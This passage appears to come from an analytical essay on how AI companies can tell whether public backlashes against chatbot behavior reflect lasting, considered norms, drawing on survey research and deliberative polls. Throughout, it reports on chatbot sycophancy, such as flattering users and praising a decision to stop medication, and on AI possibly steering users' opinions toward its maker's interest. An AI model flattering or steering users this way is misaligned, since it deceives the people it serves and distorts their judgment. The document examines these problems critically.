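Some of the turnover in a survey about a backlash will therefore come from people who haven't changed their minds. Suppose every user has a fixed view but gives the opposite answer with probability e in each survey. A user's two answers will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). If e is 6%, about 11% of users will appear to have switched, and if e is 20%, 32% will. With 600 objectors in both surveys, kappa would be about 0.77 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. So in the example where kappa is 0.75, all 120 apparent switches might be noise.

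A third survey of the same people, two weeks after the first, helps because most changes in their answers over that time will be noise. The company can then see whether many more answers have changed after six months. Asking several questions about the same objection also helps, because random errors partly cancel out.

Not all of the changes in people's choices in the kidney studies were random. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session and found that a person's models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart. Some people came to rely more on the feature they cared about most. They might have been tired and looking for a shortcut, or they might have worked out what they believed. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices alone, and they conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Researchers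 would likewise need to ask a user who objected to an AI's behavior in April but not in October why their response changed.

Both studies used invented patients and lasted about two weeks, and the participants had nothing to gain or lose. People might be steadier about a chatbot they use every day, but six months also gives them more time to change their minds. The difference between easy and hard cases probably applies to chatbots too. If users waver about whether a chatbot should be cheerful, they may just find the question hard. It would be more surprising if they wavered about whether it should encourage someone to stop taking prescribed medication.

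### Wavering answers and missing opinions

A less charitable explanation for unstable answers is that many people have no opinion and make one up when asked. The political scientist Philip Converse proposed this in 1964, after finding that people who were asked the same policy questions at different times often gave answers that bore little relation to each other. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People may give them to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

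Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions could be at fault, since someone with a firm view may read the same question one way this year and another way next year. When Achen corrected for this statistically, opinions looked much more stable. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder later got a similar result by averaging each person's answers to several questions on the same subject.

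These explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict the same inconsistent answers. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, looked for a group of people whose answers should be stable under only one of the explanations. They used American and British panels in which people gave their own position on several issues and said where the parties or candidates stood. If vague questions cause the instability, the answers of people who know where the parties stand should be about as unstable as those of people who don't.

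In a panel survey of Americans from 1972 to 1976, averaging four economic questions rather than using one raised the correlation between people's earlier and later positions from 0.43 to 0.61, so measurement error explained some of the apparent instability. But positions were far more stable among people who placed the candidates correctly on all four issues, with a correlation of 0.88, than among those who got all four wrong, with a correlation of 0.36. Freeder and colleagues conclude that Converse was mostly right, and that only about 20 to 40% of Americans hold stable views on many policy issues.

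That figure is discouraging for anyone who wants to survey the public about AI, but it may be too pessimistic for this purpose. Even people who misplaced the parties had moderately stable views on what political scientists call easy issues, such as abortion, which people can react to without knowing much. Whether a chatbot should tell people that their bad ideas are good seems like an easy issue. A survey about how a company should weight its reward signals would probably collect a lot of non-attitudes, because that question seems to require more knowledge.

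People's ratings of AI answers have the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same chatbot exchange more than once. One person scored "Hello" and a standard friendly reply at 10, then 50, then 100 on a 100-point scale. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first person had no real preference, while the second could see the answer as either balanced or evasive and judged it by whichever view came to mind.

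They examined 44 inconsistencies of this kind and classed 25 as non-attitudes. They had selected all 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points, so the result doesn't show how common non-attitudes are. It does suggest that a company shouldn't test persistence by tracking thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over six months, because many single replies contain nothing people would have a lasting opinion about.

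### Whether norms outlast irritations

The evidence so far concerns how stable people's answers are in general, but the argument from persistence requires that people keep norms longer than they keep mere dislikes. Luttrell and Togans (2020) tested something close to this in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time*. Across five studies, 1,395 people reported their attitudes to one or more of 19 topics, from coffee and Walmart to gun control, and reported them again between two days and two months later. They also said how far each attitude reflected their moral beliefs. For example, two people can dislike eating meat equally, one because of how farms treat animals and the other because of the taste.

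Luttrell and Togans found that attitudes lasted better when people saw a stronger moral basis for them. The correspondence between earlier and later attitudes was 0.85 for people who saw a relatively strong moral basis and 0.73 for people who saw a weak one. The difference remained after they accounted for how certain or conflicted people felt, but it varied by topic and was reversed for coffee and recycling.

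This supports the claim that norms endure, but it gives less support to the claim that irritations fade. Attitudes with little moral basis were also fairly stable over these periods, at 0.73. Someone who dislikes Walmart this month will probably dislike it next month, whether or not they think it has done anything wrong. Irritation with a chatbot might fade faster, because people get used to software they use every day, but developers can't assume that every mere dislike will disappear within a few weeks. An objection that persists for two months is therefore only weak evidence of a considered norm.

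Moral *language* is an even weaker guide. A study of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, reported by Carnegie Mellon University, found that people who used moral language were, overall, more likely to change their position. The exceptions were people who tweeted about protecting others or about loyalty to their group, whose views were steadier. In surveys, people say whether their attitude is a moral one, but people who post may use moral words because they are angry or want to persuade. A developer can't safely assume that users who post "this is unethical" will still think so months later.

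A study of personalized chatbots allows a longer comparison of people's wishes about AI. In 2023, 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote a few sentences describing how they wanted AI to behave. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recruited 530 of them again two years later and released data linking what each person wanted in 2023 to what they wanted at the follow-up.

Such data could show whether people's views on what they want from AI in general are more stable than their scores for particular replies. They would be less useful for measuring how long norms last, because many of the answers are probably wishes rather than norms, and nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't take part the second time.

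### Estimating firmness in the first week

A developer usually can't wait six months. Daniel Yankelovich, the pollster whose stages of public judgment came up earlier, had a method for guessing in advance which opinions would last. According to MediaPost, it came out of a two-year research project in the early 1980s, and he called it the Mushiness Index. Faunalytics' *Overcoming The Illusion Of Public Opinion*, written for animal advocates, lists the four things it asks people about:

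- how much the issue affects them personally;
- whether they feel they have enough information about it;
- how often they discuss it with family and friends; and
- how firm their position is.

Opinions are mushy, or likely to change, when the people who hold them feel unaffected by the issue and uninformed about it, rarely discuss it and aren't sure of their position. A company could ask a sample of users about all four on the second day of a backlash. If most objectors had firm opinions, the company would have some reason to expect the objection to last.

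The index was not designed to find norms, and its question about personal effects could mislead a developer. A user might find ChatGPT's flattery easy to ignore but think it is wrong to flatter people who are losing touch with reality. The index would rate this user's opinion as mushier because the user isn't personally affected, although an objection on behalf of someone else is more likely to express a norm than a complaint about one's own experience. For AI backlashes, it would be better to report the answer about personal effects separately. The index also relies on people's own sense that they know enough, which may come from seeing one screenshot many times.

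Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, describes a simpler test that he developed with a colleague at Gallup. After people say what they want, the interviewer asks how upset they would be if the opposite happened. Moore tried this in New York City, where the government was adding bicycle lanes. In two other polls, where people were asked to choose a side, support was overwhelming and only 6 or 7% were undecided. In Moore's poll, most people would not be upset either way, and the rest split about evenly between supporters and opponents.

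If a company asked users in the same way how upset they would be if it kept a disputed behavior, many of the objectors would probably say they wouldn't be very upset. Moore treats such people as having no opinion, because they are willing to go along with whatever the authorities decide. That is reasonable for someone with no strong feelings about bicycle lanes, but less so for someone who thinks a practice is wrong and long ago stopped expecting anyone to fix it.

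### Why a norm can seem to fade

In September 2006 Facebook introduced News Feed, which showed users a running list of their friends' activity on the site. Users could already see this information, but only by visiting each friend's page. Hundreds of thousands of users joined protest groups within days. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, apologized and added privacy controls, but kept the feed. The protest died down, and the feed became the center of the product.

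The protest could have stopped for several reasons that look the same from the outside. Some of the protesters probably came to love the change, and technology companies often treat this as proof that users complain about every change and then come to love it. Others may have got what they wanted from the new controls, got used to something they still thought was wrong, or stayed because leaving would have meant losing touch with friends. Some evidence suggests that the norm survived. In late 2007 Facebook launched Beacon, which told people's friends what they had bought on other websites, and users protested about exposure again. Downs's account allows for this, since an issue that has dropped out of the news can return when something revives it.

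Software designers call the more innocent explanation change aversion. Users are often dissatisfied after a redesign, even if the new version is better, because they have to relearn what they already knew how to do. The dissatisfaction usually wears off with practice, and if it doesn't, the new version may really be worse. Some of the users who found GPT-5 cold when it replaced GPT-4o were presumably experiencing this. Change aversion is the best reason to give persistence some weight, because an objection that goes away with practice alone was almost certainly a passing irritation.

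Complaints can also fade because repeated exposure dulls people's reactions to behavior they would still condemn if they thought about it. After three months of ChatGPT calling every question brilliant, a user might stop noticing but still say "of course not" if asked whether a chatbot ought to praise a foolish plan. A company that measured only complaints would wrongly count that user as having accepted the behavior.

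Other people notice but have given up. The communication researchers Nora Draper and Joseph Turow use the term "digital resignation" for wanting to control what companies know about you but believing that you can't. In a national survey that Turow led, most Americans wanted control over what marketers learn about them but had come to accept that they have little. Draper and Turow argue that companies encourage this attitude, for example by writing privacy policies that hardly anyone can follow. If so, a company can cause the silence that it then takes as consent. Resignation seems at least as likely with chatbots, since a user who objects to a model's behavior can't see how the company trained it and may find similar behavior in the alternatives.

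Downs's conditions make this worse because the problems that lose public attention fastest are the ones that hurt a minority while most people benefit. A developer should least want to miss a norm against those problems. The people harmed may keep objecting, but there are too few of them to keep the total number of objections high, so a developer won't see that they persist without a panel.

The claim that considered norms don't fade is roughly right about what people believe, but often wrong about what they say and do in public. When a backlash goes quiet, the company has to ask people whether they still object, because they may have stopped protesting without changing their minds.

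### Why an irritation can last

The opposite error is to treat an objection as considered just because it persists. Unconsidered objections most often persist out of habit. People who have complained about a product for months may go on complaining without thinking about it again, and the more often they have said something in public, the more awkward it is to take back. An online community built around a grievance can also keep its members irritated long after the feeling would have faded in someone on their own, because it gives them new examples every day and an audience that enjoys them.

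Organized campaigns deliberately keep a backlash going after the news cycle by collecting signatures, reminding supporters of anniversaries and suggesting what to say. The campaign to keep GPT-4o went on for months, but its duration alone can't show how many supporters had considered the arguments against their position.

In a study of policy opinions, Freeder and colleagues found that people who knew the parties' positions had stable views mainly when they agreed with their own party. Some had probably chosen a party that already shared their view, but others may have adopted the party's position. Freeder and colleagues don't claim to know which was more common. A person can give the same answer for four years because a trusted leader keeps repeating it. If AI behavior becomes a party issue, opinions about it may grow more stable without anyone having thought harder.

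People who organize a campaign still deserve a hearing. Nearly every norm that reluctant institutions have been persuaded to accept had a campaign behind it, and the people a practice hurts most have the best reason to start one. Organizing shouldn't make them less credible. A developer can check whether the objection has also lasted among people who have no contact with the campaign. If so, the campaign can't fully explain its persistence. Otherwise, the campaigners may still be right, but their persistence is weak evidence that the wider public shares their norm.

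### Measuring persistence properly

An objection persists if the same people, asked privately after the news coverage ends, still judge the behavior wrong, and do so more consistently than chance would predict. Some of them should have no connection to a campaign. This is a stricter test than whether people are still complaining. People who have stopped complaining count as having dropped the objection only if they say they now find the behavior acceptable.

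To measure this, a company would survey a random sample of users in the first week, including users who haven't complained. It would ask in several differently worded questions whether it is wrong for a chatbot to treat *anyone* this way, and how firmly they hold that view. It would repeat the questions after two weeks, to measure how inconsistent people's answers are, and again after about six months. People should answer before they see their previous responses, because it is easier to endorse an earlier answer than to reject it. The company should then ask people whose answers changed to explain why, since they might have learned something, got used to the behavior, given up, or decided that the company had fixed the problem.

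By the time news coverage fades, the company has often fixed or withdrawn the behavior that people objected to. After OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, users had no reason to keep complaining, so their silence doesn't show whether they held a lasting norm. A company can still ask users whether it would be wrong to bring the behavior back, and it will learn more by describing a specific exchange than by asking about "sycophancy", a word that many users may not know.

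When people drop out of a panel, an objection can look more durable than it is. In the largest of Luttrell and Togans' studies, 59% of the people invited to the second survey completed it, and those who felt more conflicted were less likely to. If the same thing happens in a survey about AI, the people who remain will be unusually sure of their views. A company should at least compare the first-week answers of those who stayed and those who left. If the survey is about a chatbot, the company should also try to reach people who have cancelled their accounts, since some may have left because of the behavior in question.

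Even a well-run panel can't show whether people have thought about what they are saying. For example, someone may object for six months because they wrongly believe the company deliberately made its model flatter people, and nobody has corrected them. They may also never have considered what they would lose if the company did what they asked.

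## Endorsement on reflection

People endorse an objection on reflection if they stand by it after they have had time to calm down, learned the relevant facts, heard the opposing reasons and considered the downsides of a fix. This marker is useful because a passing irritation usually depends on something that reflection removes. The objector may have been angry, had the facts wrong, not noticed that other people liked the behavior, or assumed that a fix would have no downsides. A considered norm depends on none of these, so it should persist when a researcher removes them.

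Endorsement on reflection comes closest of the four markers to the definition of a considered norm, but it is still only evidence of one. No researcher can supply every relevant fact and opposing reason, and people asked to reflect may just wait for the next question instead.

### What counts as endorsement

Someone who objects in April and again in October may not have thought about the matter in between. The second objection counts as reflection only if something happened in the meantime that could have changed their mind.

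Endorsing an objection also differs from approving of one's own attitude. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1971 that people have desires about their desires. An addict may want a drug and also want to be rid of the craving. A user may enjoy hearing that their novel is brilliant and wish that they didn't. A thumbs-up records only the enjoyment, which helps explain why it can mislead a developer. But Frankfurt was concerned with how a person wants to be, whereas a norm is about how companies should treat everyone. A user could be content with their own taste for flattery and still believe that companies shouldn't build AI that flatters people.

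Other philosophers, such as Peter Railton, ask what a person would want if they were fully informed. Developers appeal to a similar idea. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its chatbot to behave, says that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Claude has to guess what a user would endorse, because nobody can consult a fully informed version of that user.

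Guessing what people would think on reflection may be the best anyone can do in the middle of a conversation, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute with the public. A company that thinks it has the facts will easily conclude that informed users would agree with it. The marker therefore counts only what people actually say after reflecting.

### Judging events by the preferences they produce

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, give reflective endorsement a mathematical form. They are concerned with AI systems that change what people want over months of use. They write τ for the whole course of events, which includes the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, what the AI does and how it presents itself. They write θ_T for the person's preferences at the end, at time T. Their score is:

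J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

D_refl is how dissatisfied the person is with the whole course of events, judged by their final preferences. It is high if, looking back, they would have preferred a readily available alternative. The AI's way of behaving is acceptable only if J_refl stays below a tolerance, ε_refl, that the designer sets.

Suppose dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and the tolerance is 3. A chatbot criticizes a user's business plan, and in the first week the user's dissatisfaction is 7. A year later the user is glad to have avoided a bad loan, and their dissatisfaction is 1. The chatbot's behavior is acceptable under the formula, which seems right, although it would have been unacceptable if judged by ratings from the first week.

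Now suppose the chatbot had praised the plan and everything else the user did. After a year the user expects praise, has drifted away from friends who disagreed, and also scores 1, so this chatbot passes too. The formula's weakness is that it relies on preferences the events themselves may have shaped. Many of the people who protested in August 2025 at losing GPT-4o would probably have endorsed the months in which they became attached to it, but their endorsement can't show whether the attachment was good for them.

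In addition to this formula, Kanwal and Tran limit how far and how fast an AI may move someone's preferences away from where a baseline would have taken them. They also require that the AI not make the person's relevant factual beliefs less accurate. They leave open how to measure dissatisfaction and which baseline to use. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, for an AI that teaches, a human tutor.

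A developer facing a backlash shouldn't ask only long-standing users to reflect, because the AI's behavior has had less chance to shape the preferences of new users and people who have left. Any reflection exercise also shares the formula's weakness, since the exercise itself helps shape people's final preferences.

### Asking again after a delay

The easiest test is to let people cool down and ask again. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, tried this with ratings of chatbot answers. They built a browser extension called BITE, which asks people to rate a conversation straight away and again when they have probably acted on it. BITE times the second request by looking for related email, so someone who had asked for travel advice might see the follow-up questions when a booking confirmation arrived.

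Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them twice, on average 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed 40 times, and in 32 of those cases they fell.

Eight people are far too few to show how users in general revise their judgments. Most of them were students, and most of what BITE captured was homework. Each person supplied several ratings, so the 71 pairs of ratings are weaker evidence than pairs from 71 different people would be. Of the five qualities compared, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and a standard correction for five comparisons would lower the threshold to 0.01. The study had no comparison group, and BITE itself may have caused some of the change, since one participant said that the repeated questions made them notice how affirming the chatbot was.

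The interviews are more informative than the counts. Participants described changing their minds after trying the chatbot's advice or checking it. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy based on what ChatGPT said, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Delay seems to matter largely because it gives people a chance to learn more. A user who posts an angry screenshot may learn nothing more in the next two days, and asking again would then test only whether the anger has passed.

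### Correcting the facts

A researcher can speed up this reflection by correcting people's factual mistakes. In April 2025, some users may have believed that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT flatter them. The researcher could explain that, according to OpenAI, several changes had together weakened a check on flattery, and nobody had tested for flattery before release. Users who then drop the complaint were objecting to the company's motive, while those who say a chatbot still shouldn't behave that way are objecting to the behavior.

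Researchers have to correct mistakes that make a company look good as well as those that make it look bad. For example, some people who aren't bothered by flattery from AI don't know that users have reported a chatbot praising their decision to stop taking medication. If researchers correct only the mistakes that make a company look bad, they will find that reflection makes people more forgiving.

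Users also lack facts they could hardly discover for themselves. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, published in November 2026, compared four versions of one model. The objective version was instructed to put accuracy first, two others were instructed to be mildly or strongly sycophantic, and the baseline had no special instructions. In one test, a simulated user kept pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The objective version ended with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

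In a separate study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. Average ratings for respect were 3.66 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. In another study, 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails, and the quality of their final drafts didn't differ detectably between versions.

The experiment doesn't show that people prefer flattery to truth. The accuracy scores came from a different task, so people weren't choosing between a pleasant wrong answer and an unpleasant right one. The objective version may also have been rated lower because of its tone, which the researchers didn't vary separately from its willingness to disagree.

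The study does show how much a rating can leave out. A good follow-up would tell people how often their assistant gave in to pressure, then ask whether a chatbot ought to work that way. Some would probably change their minds, since truthfulness was the value people mentioned most often in an international survey the paper cites. Others might say they want the assistant to be accurate but more polite. A developer could act on that answer without making the model less candid.

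### Stating the cost

People who know all the facts about a chatbot's behavior may still assume that changing it would have no drawbacks. Daniel Yankelovich's figures for President Clinton's health plan show how much such an assumption can affect support. The plan had 71% support before pollsters mentioned its costs and 34% afterward.

To apply this to a backlash, a company would ask a random half of its sample whether it should stop its chatbot from flattering users, and the other half whether it should do so even if the chatbot became worse at math and coding. OpenAI faced roughly this choice in April 2025, when it went back to a version that was still sycophantic but had gains in those subjects. If 60% say yes to the first question and 50% to the second, most of the support doesn't depend on assuming that the chatbot would stay as good at math and coding. If only 25% say yes to the second,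 most of it does.

The drawbacks described to people have to be realistic, because a company can get people to drop nearly any objection by describing the remedy with the worst drawbacks. A question that mentions only the drawbacks of change will also push people toward the status quo, so a fair version would include the drawbacks of leaving the behavior alone. Even then, people's first answer on hearing about a drawback may not be their last. In Yankelovich's stages of public judgment, people resist trade-offs before they weigh them, so a steep initial drop in support for the objection may partly reflect that resistance.

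People can also think a practice is wrong and be unwilling to give something up to end it. A freelancer who depends on a chatbot for work may think its flattery is wrong but refuse to accept weaker coding to get rid of it. Researchers should therefore ask separately whether the behavior is wrong and whether the company should change it given the trade-off. A developer who asked only the second question would record the freelancer as having no objection, when the freelancer holds the norm but ranks it below earning a living.

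### Deliberative polls on chatbots

A deliberative poll combines all these tests with group discussion. Researchers survey a representative sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, so that the researchers can subtract changes in opinion that would have happened anyway.

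For a backlash, the most useful figure is the share of objectors who still object after deliberating, compared with a control group. Suppose 600 people object in the first survey, and researchers randomly assign 300 of them to deliberate. Afterward, 225 of those 300 (75%) still object, compared with 255 of the 300 controls (85%). Some of the 45 controls who stopped objecting will have answered at random, and others will have lost interest. Deliberation reduced the objection by only 10 points, so most of these people hold their view for reasons they still accept after discussion. The researchers should also count people who begin to object after deliberating, because reflection can reveal a norm they had never needed to apply.

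Meta has commissioned the best-known deliberative polls about AI, working with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the one held in October 2023. Over a weekend, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, with arguments for and against each. Another 1,108 people served as controls.

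Some of the attitudes that the forum measured changed as follows.

| | Had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, before | After | Thought AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 62.0% | 74.3% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 61.7% | 69.0% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 64.2% | 73.6% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 59.5% | 71.3% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

People became more enthusiastic in some ways and more critical in others. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by over 11 points. In Germany, the share who thought chatbots would make people less lonely rose from 31.3% to 38.9%, though most Germans remained unconvinced.

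Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) reports that opinions about how chatbots should behave moved by as much as 20.5% on some questions. After deliberating, a majority accepted human-like chatbots as long as people are informed. Support also rose for letting chatbots draw on a user's past conversations, on the same condition. If the participants meant that condition, a company that made its chatbot more human-like without telling anyone could expect objections that people would still hold after reflection.

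Opinions that don't change are just as important. Chang and colleagues stress that participants who kept their first opinion had heard the counterarguments, so that opinion was also a considered judgment. A developer who reads only about the biggest changes in opinion will overlook the firmest norms.

Even with a control group, part of the difference between the groups may come from who chose to take part. Of the people invited to deliberate, 39% took part, compared with 74% of those assigned to be controls. Someone who discusses chatbots for a weekend is probably more curious about them than someone who only fills in a second survey.

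The 2023 forum covered chatbots that mostly talked, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Meta and Stanford held another in October 2024, about AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. About 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey took part, with around 1,000 controls. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford center that houses the lab, reports that participants wanted to choose actively whether an agent remembers them, rather than have memory on by default. This time, agreement that AI makes people less lonely fell after deliberation. The countries were different, so this may not be a trend, but deliberation clearly doesn't always make people think better of AI companions.

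The most recent of these forums with published findings took place in November 2025, with 503 people in the United States and India. Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part alongside Meta. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* says participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the risky uses with safeguards, such as the user approving an action before the agent completes it. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. The lab planned a further forum, with more companies, for later in 2026.

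All of these forums discussed general proposals rather than an ongoing protest. Such forums are also slow. Stanford published its report on the October 2023 forum the following April, whereas OpenAI had to decide about the April 2025 update within days. A company could still withdraw a disputed behavior, then hold a deliberative poll before deciding whether to bring it back.

### Whether reflection only defends the first reaction

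All of this assumes that people who reflect are open to changing their minds. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and then reason to justify them. If he is right, most angry users will stay angry when a company asks them to think it over, and will just find better arguments for their view.

Some experiments support this. Markus Kneer and colleagues ran five studies in which more than 1,800 people in total responded to thought experiments that philosophers use to test theories. They encouraged some participants to reflect, for example by making them wait before answering or asking them to give reasons. These participants gave much the same answers as the others.

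A developer could take this as good news, since it suggests that first reactions already show what people think on reflection. But it also means that asking people to think harder may be a weak test. The test can distinguish considered norms from irritation only if people who are merely irritated tend to drop their objection. If 90% of people with a considered norm stand by their objection after a minute's thought, and so do 80% of people who are merely irritated, then standing by it is very little evidence of a considered norm. Kneer and colleagues' participants reconsidered what they had already read. They didn't learn new facts, have to give something up for their view or meet someone who disagreed.

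In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) compared reflecting alone with reflecting in conversation with an AI. Their 1,173 American participants read a neutral summary of a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and gave their opinion. For seven minutes, some wrote down their reflections alone, some talked with an AI that asked questions without taking sides, and some watched an unrelated video. They all then discussed the policy in groups of three.

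| | Changed their rating before the discussion | Changed sides before the discussion | Average change by the end, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked with the AI | 30.1% | 13.8% | 0.73 |
| Wrote alone | 23.0% | 7.4% | 0.76 |
| Watched a video | 17.4% | 6.4% | 0.79 |

People who wrote alone ended that stage with slightly more extreme opinions than people who watched the video, as Haidt's view would suggest, though this was one of several exploratory comparisons. The people who talked with the AI reconsidered more. But by the end of the group discussion, average opinion change was about the same in all three conditions. Talking with the AI seems to have led sooner to changes that talking to other people would have produced anyway.

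The objection applies most strongly to reflection people do alone, and is much weaker when they have to answer someone else. The kind of question matters too. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which people became less extreme when they had to explain, step by step, how a policy would work, rather than list their reasons for supporting it. A researcher studying a backlash might therefore ask objectors to explain how a chatbot should respond to a user with a bad plan, and what would happen next, instead of asking why they object, which invites them to argue their case.

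### Who runs the reflection

A more serious worry is that whoever organizes the reflection determines where it leads, perhaps without meaning to. The organizer chooses the questions, the experts, and which facts and drawbacks to present. Meta chose the countries for the 2023 forum. One proposal there was for chatbots to draw on earlier chats, with the user's knowledge, to provide "the best user experience". The proposal's wording includes a benefit but leaves the drawbacks to the briefing materials. By the end of the weekend, more participants in every country had used a chatbot, and more thought well of AI. Their views may have changed because they learned something, but also because they had spent two days considering a product that the sponsor sells.

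An interested company can also interpret the results in its own way. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* says that the findings broadly suggest public support for "a vision for personalized AI", then describes the company's hopes for personal superintelligence. CDDRL emphasizes that participants wanted transparency, consent and control over their data, and were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making this clear. Meta's summary also mentions transparency and user controls, so the two accounts don't contradict each other, but Meta's would leave readers thinking that the public wants more personalization, and CDDRL's that it wants more protection.

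Meta's forums had some safeguards. An advisory committee vetted the briefing materials in 2023, and outside organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, did so in 2025. Stanford writes its own reports. This is much better than a company questioning its own users in private, but a balanced briefing still depends on somebody's idea of balance. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) regard deliberative polls as a good standard for how opinions should change, but they concede that nobody can be neutral in choosing what goes into a briefing.

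They used that standard to judge chatbots. In their experiment, 4,088 Americans each discussed policy proposals with one of six AI models. Many of the proposals came from Meta's 2023 forum. On average, opinions moved in the same direction as they had in the deliberative polls. Unlike the polls, though, the conversations with AI did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a chatbot would be a particularly bad guide for users reflecting on whether chatbots should flatter them.

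They also recommend special concern when an AI moves opinion away from the deliberative result in a direction that benefits its maker. This warning sign is sensible but will miss cases where the deliberative poll was itself biased, which is a real possibility when a chatbot company sponsors a poll about chatbots.

Li and colleagues, who ran their study at Google DeepMind, raise the possibility that their own AI steered people. They think it did not do so systematically, because opinions had moved about as far by the end as in the other groups, and in the same direction. That is reasonable evidence that the AI did not steer people on broadcasting, Medicaid and policing policies, but weaker evidence that it would not steer them on whether Google should change its chatbot.

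A company can measure whether its briefing steers people's answers. It could have its own staff write one briefing and its critics write another, ask independent experts to check the facts in both, and randomly assign participants to read one of them. If 70% of objectors stand by their view after reading either briefing, the result doesn't depend much on who wrote it. If 40% do after reading the company's version and 85% after reading the critics', the company has learned more about the effect of the briefings than about the norm.

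### Simulated citizens

Deliberation is expensive, so a company might want to replace the participants with AI agents that simulate them. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested this substitution against a 2017 deliberative poll in which South Koreans considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six recent models, they created 498 agents from the records of survey respondents, giving each agent the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six.

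Among the real panelists who took a side, 57.0% wanted to resume construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after the final session. The agents' starting figure ranged from 29% to 89%, depending on the model. After the debate, every model had a majority for halting construction, the opposite of what the real panel decided. All six models could name the panel's actual recommendation when asked directly.

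The debates had little effect on the result. When each agent saw only its own earlier remarks, the final figures differed from those of the debates by at most nine points. Agents were less likely to change sides when the researchers attributed an argument to a fellow participant than when they gave it no source. When the researchers presented the same argument as something the agent had said itself, 81 to 93% changed sides. A transcript of such a debate can look like persuasion when very little is taking place.

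Telling each agent its real counterpart's original answer brought the totals closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents then took the side they were given. That doesn't help a company learn whether objectors would change their minds. Jang and colleagues think such debates may be more useful for finding arguments, since the agents gave varied reasons on both sides. A developer could use the debates to draft the opposing case for a briefing, then see whether real objectors can answer it.

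## Agreement across groups with differing stakes

People can think hard about a complaint and still conclude that the right answer is the one that suits them. A developer can check for this by asking whether the objection has support within each of several groups whose members would gain or lose different things if the AI's behavior changed. This requires knowing who is objecting, which is hard to tell from the posts that make up a backlash.

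### Why posts don't show how many people agree

A small share of users write most of what appears on social media. Pew Research Center found that in the summer of 2021 the most active quarter of American adults on Twitter produced 97% of the tweets. Many people have since stopped posting. According to *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use* (2026), posting on Facebook and X (formerly Twitter) fell to nearly half of its 2020 level, and people who post about politics still tend to be the most hostile to the other party.

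Even among people who sign up for a discussion, many stay silent. Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025), in *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, put 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Only 331 of them commented, writing 5,819 comments in total. People who found the discussions toxic and disrespectful were more likely to stay silent, but among those who commented, people who found the discussions toxic wrote more. Offering people $2 for each day on which they commented narrowed the gap between frequent and infrequent posters, while reminders to be civil made no detectable difference. Whether people speak up therefore depends partly on how well they tolerate arguments, which has little to do with whether a chatbot has behaved badly.

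Others keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered. For *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025), Zhao, Yang and Bernstein surveyed members of twelve political communities on Reddit and received 439 responses. People who believed they held the minority view on a topic stayed silent 72.1% of the time, and were half as likely to post as people who believed they were in the majority. Those who do post may also not say exactly what they think. In *Silence and Noise* (2026), the opinion people were willing to post differed more from their private opinion when they expected less support.

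Zhao and colleagues give an example in which social media posts did not reflect the views of the people who had been insulted. In 2019, a racist photograph of the governor of Virginia surfaced. Social media users condemned the governor almost unanimously, and leading politicians demanded a resignation. But a poll found that most Virginians, and Black Virginians especially, were more inclined to let the governor stay.

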